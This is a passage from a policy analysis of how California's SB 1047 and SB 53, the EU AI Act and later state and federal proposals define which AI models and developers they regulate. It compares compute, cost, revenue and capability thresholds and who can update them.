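The bill's duties on developers also had limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported that amendments had restricted key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". Once someone else had downloaded an open-weight model, its developer no longer had to be able to shut down that copy. Testing before release was more important for open-weight models because little could be done about them afterwards.

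### The EU's separate rules for models and uses

California could regulate both models and their uses. SB 1047 stated that its duties applied in addition to those under other laws, and Heim and Koessler argue that most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and their uses. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A separate part of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as triaging emergency patients and controlling safety in the electricity supply. Companies that provide systems for these uses have to manage risks and make human oversight possible, and organisations that use the systems have some duties too. The duties for high-risk uses don't depend on how much compute went into the model.

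The table shows how the examples would fare, assuming that the large model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the EU's high-risk rules apply.

| System | SB 1047 | EU rules for models | EU rules for uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model answering a shop's customers | All duties for the developer, none for the shop | Extra duties for systemic risk | Customers must know that they are talking to an AI system |
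| The same model sorting emergency patients | All duties for the developer, none for the hospital | The same extra duties | High-risk duties for the system's provider and the hospital |
| Small specialised model sorting emergency patients | None | None | The same high-risk duties |
| Small specialised model controlling grid safety | None | None | High-risk duties for the system's provider and the utility |

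SB 1047 was meant to address only the models themselves. Wiener told Lofgren that California's legislature usually considers such proposals one at a time, and he listed other AI bills he supported. One of them, AB 2930, would have made developers and users of automated decision tools assess each tool's purpose, data and statistical methods. That would have addressed critical decision-making directly, but the legislature did not pass the bill in 2024.

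Newsom did sign some narrower laws that regulate particular uses of AI. UCSF's *Governor Newsom Announces New AI Safety Initiatives* (2024), a summary for people working on medical AI, describes two. AB 3030 requires certain health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written messages about their care. SB 1120 requires health insurers that use AI to review treatment to base the review on the patient's medical history and circumstances. Both laws apply regardless of the model's size.

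Rules for uses apply to far more organisations than compute thresholds do. Mowshowitz warned that they would burden the small companies that opponents of SB 1047 wanted to protect. He quoted Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill but also worried about regulating uses. Ball pointed out that would-be state contractors already had to document all their uses of generative AI. This wider burden is not a reason to leave hospitals unregulated, but legislatures should expect it if they regulate uses instead of models.

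### How much of the objection applies to critical harms

Newsom's point about high-risk environments is partly right even for critical harms. A small model with direct control of a power grid or a chemical plant could do enormous damage, and no sensible compute threshold would cover it, because a threshold low enough to include a $14,000 training run would also include a large share of all AI research. But the danger comes mostly from the control that the operator has given the model. Ordinary software with the same control could cause the same accident, so the regulators of power stations and chemical plants are better placed to prevent it than an office that regulates models by their training compute.

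A large model also poses less risk when it answers shop questions under close monitoring than when anyone can download it. SB 1047's rules on release took account of this, but its standing duties did not. Heim and Koessler say that a law can require precautions on the basis of compute, but should let developers drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. Newsom could have made a good argument for amending the bill on this point.

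Critical decision-making mostly concerns other harms. A model that wrongly denies someone treatment, a loan or a job can do serious damage, but usually to one person at a time. The exception is a very widely used system, where a single fault can hurt many people at once, as when hundreds of hospitals rely on the same model to set drug doses and one error could kill many patients. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to find the most widely used models, although that would miss a popular model trained with very little compute.

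Sensitive data has the least to do with critical harms. A leak of medical records violates people's privacy but does not cause mass casualties. Data about dangerous viruses could contribute to them, as the tests of Evo 2 suggest, but Newsom probably meant personal information.

Most of Newsom's objection is therefore an argument for passing other laws alongside SB 1047. The bill would not have protected people from many of the harms AI can cause, but Wiener never claimed it would. The objection gives much less reason to think that the thresholds selected the wrong general-purpose models.

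### Newsom's request for more evidence

Newsom also refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant evidence of what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what risks follow. It is reasonable to want such evidence, given how little explanation there was for the 10^26 figure.

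On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other academics, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help develop guardrails for deploying generative AI (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). He also ordered state agencies to expand their assessment of potential catastrophic risks. The experts published their final report in June 2025, and the California Governor's Office (2025) described it as a policy framework based on an empirical analysis of the technology.

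But SB 1047 would itself have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents to the state. Mowshowitz asked why a governor who wanted to restrict uses did not want to find out what the models could do. According to a 2025 California Assembly analysis, if capabilities jump suddenly, a state that has waited for stronger evidence may be unprepared or may even find it too late to reduce the risk.

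Newsom soon departed from his context objection by signing SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model using the same 10^26 figure, regardless of whether the model is used in a shop or a hospital. The California Governor's Office presented the law as building on the experts' report.

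## Who could change the numbers, and what later laws used instead

SB 1047's drafters expected the threshold of 10^26 operations to go out of date, so the final text let a state agency change it. Only the legislature could change the dollar amounts. Because a new model had to meet both tests to be covered, the agency had much less control over which new models the law covered than it would have had if compute were the only test.

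### The agency's power over compute

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating the compute thresholds of 10^26 operations for a new model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. This provision, at least, expressly tied the thresholds to risk. According to the final text reproduced by AGORA, the updated definition had to reflect developments in technology and science and apply to models that "pose significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms".

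The agency had to consider how much compute developers had used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to consider similar thresholds in federal law or guidance, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

The first factor considered only covered models. If every dangerous covered model had used more than 10^27 operations, that would have been evidence for raising the threshold. A dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations would have been evidence for lowering it, but the factor left out such a model because it was not covered. For evidence like that, the agency would have had to rely on the scientific literature or on information from outsiders. The federal factor would also have given little guidance, since Trump rescinded the order behind the 10^26 figure two years before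 the first regulations were due.

No regulation could have taken effect until a new Board of Frontier Models approved it. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. These five would have been one member of the open-source community, one member of the AI industry, and experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. Nobody on the board could have had a financial interest in a company it regulated, which would have excluded most employees of the leading AI developers. Because the governor would have appointed a majority of the board and could have dismissed those appointees, a governor who disliked a proposed threshold would have had a good chance of stopping it.

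If the agency missed the deadline, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it adopted new ones. This would have avoided a gap in the law, but anyone who preferred the old numbers could have benefited from the delay.

The definition had no separate rule for models that already existed. Under a literal reading, raising the threshold to 10^27 would have ended the duties for every model trained with an amount of compute between the old threshold and the new one. This would have exempted some of the harmless models that stayed covered after testing, but also dangerous models of the same size. Lowering the threshold would have covered models that developers had already trained without the required shutdown capability or safety protocol.

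### A dangerous model that cost $6 million

Suppose that tests in 2027 showed that a model trained for $6 million, roughly what DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3, could materially help someone make a biological weapon. At the price assumed earlier:

$6 million ÷ $1.39 per 10^18 operations ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 operations

The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^24 operations with the board's approval, and the model would then have met it. But the law would not have covered the model at any compute threshold, because its $6 million cost was about a seventeenth of the $100 million cost threshold.

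The agency had very little room to lower the compute threshold for new models. At $1.39 per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and a model trained with less than that could not meet the cost test. The agency could therefore have lowered the effective threshold by at most 28%, and not at all once the price fell to $1. On the price trend used earlier, that would have happened around 2025, well before the first regulations were due. The agency could have raised the effective threshold at any price by setting the compute threshold above the number of operations $100 million could buy.

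The agency had more freedom over the fine-tuning threshold, since $10 million bought about a quarter of the operations it required. But the agency still could not have brought someone who spent $6 million on fine-tuning a covered model under the law.

The inflation adjustment made this slightly worse. At 3% inflation, the $100 million threshold would have risen to about $134 million after ten years, while the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would probably have kept falling.

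The legislature had a reason for this arrangement, since it assured a company planning to spend $6 million on training that no agency would suddenly place it under a law written for much larger companies. But the state would have needed a new act to cover the dangerous model in this example. California's legislature can pass an urgent bill quickly with a two-thirds vote in each house, so the delay need not have lasted years. The bill's supporters would still have had to win that vote against companies that had relied on the exemption.

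Critics also complained that nobody could update the bill to use measures other than size and cost. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they feared that it would become obsolete, covering routine development while missing small models with worrying capabilities. They were right about the small models, but their fear about routine development was less well founded, since the agency could have raised the compute threshold.

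### Which way should a threshold move?

Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. More efficient training favours lowering it, while evidence that models are harmless, or having too many developers to manage, favours raising it. Which way it should move depends on its purpose. If a law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, the threshold should fall as developers learn to reach that capability with less compute. If the law is meant to examine the first models that might have new capabilities, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs.

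SB 1047's purpose clause fits the first aim better, because it referred to risk and did not mention whether a model was new or advanced. Wiener described 10^26 as a signal to begin testing, which fits the second aim.

Hooker's proposal for a threshold that adjusts automatically each year would remove the wait for an agency or legislature to act, but someone would still have to choose whether the threshold rises or falls. The table shows both versions, starting at 10^26 operations in 2024. One grows fourfold a year, like the largest training runs, and the other falls to a third of its value each year, in line with the older estimate of efficiency gains.

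| Year | Threshold that rises with the largest runs | Fixed threshold | Threshold that falls with efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

After four years, the two self-adjusting thresholds differ by a factor of about 20,000. The rising one would have covered very few models, because it started above the largest known training runs of 2024 and would have grown as fast as they did. Without a cost test, the falling one would have covered the $6 million model by 2028, along with runs that cost about $430,000 at the prices projected earlier, including many by universities and startups.

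*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article on how laws define the AI systems they regulate, warns that definitions based on operations may not last because new architectures are making training more efficient. A threshold that falls over time addresses that concern only if it falls at roughly the right rate. If the formula assumed a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, which is within the range of serious estimates, the threshold in the last column would be 10^22 in 2028 instead of 1.2 × 10^24. Legislators who adopted such a formula would have to choose a rate that researchers still dispute. The equal-performance clause in the spring drafts avoided this problem by fixing a level of performance instead of a rate of progress.

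### What California's expert group recommended

The group that Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its chapter on scoping, or deciding whom a law covers, describes four kinds of threshold, each with a parallel in existing law.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
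| The developer | Number of employees | US firms with ten or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping records of workplace injuries |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Some factories need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

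Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold based on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to protect startups, a test based on company size makes sense. If it is to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, the law should use tests of those capabilities. By that standard, SB 1047's natural threshold would have been a capability test like the one in its first draft.

They then give three practical considerations that may justify a different choice. A measure should be available early enough for developers to prepare, people should agree on how to calculate it, and outsiders should be able to check it. Outside checks matter because a company that decides for itself whether a law applies may decide that it does not. They report that an earlier AI law in New York had this problem. SB 1047's cost test was vulnerable to it too, because it relied on the developer's own "reasonable" assessment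 of market prices.

Training compute does well on the first consideration and fairly well on the second. The third is less clear, because outsiders can hardly check how much compute a developer used in its own data centre, while anyone with access to a model can repeat a capability test. Bommasani and colleagues conclude, as do Heim and Koessler, that compute thresholds should not be used alone and may work best as an initial filter. Bommasani and colleagues find capability tests and measures of impact promising, but note that there is no agreement on which tests to trust, and that the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it.

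They also advise lawmakers to allow a measure to be replaced, as well as its value changed. SB 1047 would have allowed only changes to the value. The EU's AI Act is more flexible, because the Commission's criteria for adding a model also include its energy use and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk but falls below the numerical thresholds.

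More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of the report. Those who discussed thresholds broadly agreed that they should change over time. Some called compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but everyone who discussed compute accepted that it had significant flaws. One commenter, the legal research organisation LawAI, called compute an "excellent initial filter" and suggested combining it with exemptions, different levels of duties and capability tests. To keep thresholds up to date, LawAI recommended a clear statement of the law's purpose, regular reviews, and a body with the information and expertise to carry them out.

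Bommasani and colleagues wanted laws to consider more than a model's size, but they accepted compute as a first step and explicitly took no position on particular bills. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’*, slightly overstated their view by reporting that they agreed with Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 had targeted large models regardless of risk. Bommasani and colleagues also described SB 1047 as using a $100 million cost threshold, without mentioning that a new model also had to exceed 10^26 operations.

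They also did not propose a number. Newsom had asked for an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The chapter explains well what a threshold should do, but it does not estimate how much compute a model needs before it becomes dangerous, so a legislature that wanted to replace 10^26 would have had to find the new figure elsewhere.

### Regulating companies instead of models

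In a Carnegie Endowment paper published the same month (2025), Dean Ball, who had argued that reasoning models undermined compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules based on a model's properties may quickly go out of date. They added that letting a regulator update the rules may not help much, because choosing new criteria is also hard. They suggested instead regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models. American law already takes this approach in finance and insurance, where companies' risky products also change quickly.

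Regulating large developers as companies, rather than model by model, would solve several of the problems that SB 1047's thresholds had with them. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but a rule for the company could cover both. It could also cover a small model distilled from a large one, or a model improved through reinforcement learning, without anyone having to decide which operations counted toward a threshold. The company would also have duties while it tested a model or used it internally, because those duties wouldn't depend on the model's release.

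A threshold based on developer size does not cover dangerous models from small organisations. It would exclude the $6 million model if its developer were small, and it would exclude a biological model from a university. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against ordinary measures of company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek as a fairly small developer with an influential model. Even OpenAI and Anthropic could count as small if a law measured size by number of employees. A test of total size would also cover a large retailer or bank that was only experimenting with AI.

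A law can combine the two approaches by using compute to identify companies that train very large models, then using each company's size to decide what it must do. California chose this combination three months later.

### SB 53's definitions

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foundation models are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. This makes the definition narrower in one respect than SB 1047's, which covered any kind of AI model. A very large model that could only predict the shapes of proteins would probably fall outside SB 53's definition.

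The new law also specifies which compute to count. Its definition, quoted by the California Department of Technology, adds the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The model in the earlier example, with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, would therefore total 1.1 × 10^26 and be a frontier model. The definition still does not mention distillation.

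Adding up all the compute could have been hard on small companies. If a startup downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it for $2,000, the modified model would still be above the threshold. But the law treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the startup has no duties as one. This definition removed the need for SB 1047's separate fine-tuning thresholds and closed the gap at $10 million. It also means that nobody takes on those duties for a version that a small company has cheaply made more dangerous.

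SB 53 also has no $100 million cost threshold. Instead, it has a second category, the large frontier developer, for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This includes revenue from business unrelated to AI.

Revenue determines only how much of the law applies to a frontier developer. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its models, report serious safety incidents to the state and follow rules to protect whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

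This is a better use of a financial test than SB 1047's, because a new model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations remains a frontier model no matter how cheap computing becomes. The table compares how the laws treat several cases with how a rule covering everything a large AI company develops would treat them. It uses the 2026 price from the previous comparison of Claude models, at which 1.5 × 10^26 operations cost $94 million.

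| Model and developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Rule for large AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $2 billion | Not covered | All duties | Covered |
| 1.5 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $50 million | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, revenue of $2 billion | Not covered | Not a frontier model | Covered |
| $6 million training run, revenue of $50 million | Not covered | Not a frontier model | Not covered |

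The model in the third row resembles Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's ASL-3 models, if Sonnet 4.6 used about as much compute as Epoch AI estimated for Sonnet 4. Such a model may not be a frontier model under SB 53, but its developer still has to publish a risk framework because of its larger models. None of the three rules covers the model in the last row.

A company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the basic duties. Brookings mentions a worry that the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where a small change in size brings a large change in duties. A company with revenue of $490 million would have some reason to delay earning another $11 million, but it seems unlikely to give up much growth to avoid publishing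 a framework.

### A review that can only recommend

A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department then sends recommendations to the legislature, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, and only the legislature can change the numbers.

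The department can recommend a wider range of changes than SB 1047's agency could have made, but it can't make any of them itself. It can recommend changing the revenue test, and nothing in the text prevents it from suggesting a measure other than compute.

The department must consider five factors:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It has to follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes.
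2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them.
4. How simple it is to determine who is covered.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three factors closely match the practical considerations in the expert group's report. The law follows the group's starting point, that a threshold should fit the law's purpose, less closely. None of the five factors covers how dangerous models of a given size have proved to be, which was the first thing SB 1047's agency had to consider. The department can consider such evidence, because the law also tells it to assess recent developments relevant to the law's purposes. But the factors favour measures that are available early, simple and easy to check, and training compute is usually simpler and available earlier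 than the result of a capability test.

SB 53 also gives the department a different target. Its definition is supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", whereas SB 1047's thresholds were supposed to cover those that posed a significant risk. These aims can require opposite changes. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2026 would have used about a thirtieth as much compute as the largest one. The department could reasonably conclude that such a model was no longer at the frontier and recommend a threshold of 10^27 operations.

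By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10^27 would exclude both Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic had applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4. A model doesn't become less dangerous because someone else has trained a larger one. The argument for raising the threshold is that the state has limited staff and learns most from the newest models. That is a reasonable argument for a law meant to gather information, but it would be a poor one for a law meant to keep dangerous models under control.

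The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. It asked about each of the three definitions separately and reserved the right to publish responses with respondents' names. Its page for the review includes no responses, so it doesn't show who wanted the threshold raised, lowered or replaced. In early August 2026, nearly five months before the deadline, the register of agency reports in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report from the department.

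A change recommended at the start of 2027 would apply from 2028 unless legislators treated it as urgent, because most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they pass. If training efficiency triples each year, developers will by then need about a twelfth of the compute that they needed for the same capability when Newsom signed SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, led by Scott Singer, on carrying out SB 53, still listed which companies to cover among California's open design choices in November 2026. It presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. The yearly review could use that evidence, but reports only from developers above the 10^26 threshold will reveal little about what it misses.

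### New York, Illinois and Congress

The original definition in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much closer to SB 1047's. It had a similar compute threshold, a $100 million cost threshold and a clause covering distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. In March 2026, the legislature removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause and adopted California's wording.

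With the cost threshold deleted, the law will keep covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. Deleting the distillation clause removed a provision that addressed a known weakness of compute thresholds, which is that they can miss capable models distilled from larger ones. New York seems to have preferred matching California's definition to covering more models, which is understandable, since the same few companies have to comply with both laws. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that states harmonise their rules to reduce that burden.

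According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify* describes both laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. Connecticut took a narrower approach based on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

In Congress, a bipartisan House draft would create a federal definition, which California's Department of Technology would have to follow as far as SB 53's purposes allowed. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the policy framework behind it would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a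 rich company with no products, which counts as small under SB 53. Counting only AI revenue would leave out a retailer with large sales and a small AI laboratory. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, but many of its smaller competitors would be exempt, so the proposal doesn't obviously favour it.

All of these proposals still begin with large models or large developers, but coverage now depends mostly on the company's finances rather than a model's training cost.

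### What Newsom's acceptance of 10^26 shows

Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 figure a year after the veto, which showed that he was willing to accept training compute as a way to choose models for some purposes. That weakens his suggestion that a law has to consider how people use models.

His two decisions are still compatible. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, whereas SB 1047 also required a shutdown capability and yearly audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Covering a harmless model does less damage when its developer only has to write a report, so a governor can accept a crude threshold for light duties but not for heavy ones. Newsom could have made that argument in his veto message, but he criticised the threshold itself.

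Newsom's warning about small models also applies to SB 53, which he signed and which doesn't cover them. Small models might still become as dangerous as large ones. If SB 1047 would have given the public a false sense of security, SB 53 could too, and may be even more likely to because it is in force.

Later laws kept the 10^26 threshold, but that isn't good evidence that it was the right number, because lawmakers mostly borrowed it from one another rather than studying dangerous models independently. The figure came from a federal order that did not explain it. Wiener copied it into SB 1047, SB 53 kept it, and New York copied California's wording. Lawmakers had good practical reasons to reuse the number, since companies already knew it and could calculate whether they had passed it.

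California may soon have to decide again which AI developers to regulate. In November 2026, the Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of the thresholds, recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing and giving the state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes baseline standards for "all AI developers", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises an Anadolu news agency report, describes requirements for major developers of advanced models.

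The second description is more plausible, since most university projects could not carry out independent testing at every stage of training. The recommendations need legislation, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If they want the new duties to apply only to major developers, they will have to define that term, and the easiest definition to reuse is the one in SB 53. The duties would then be closer to those that Newsom vetoed, and mistakes about which models to cover would have more serious consequences than they do under the present law.
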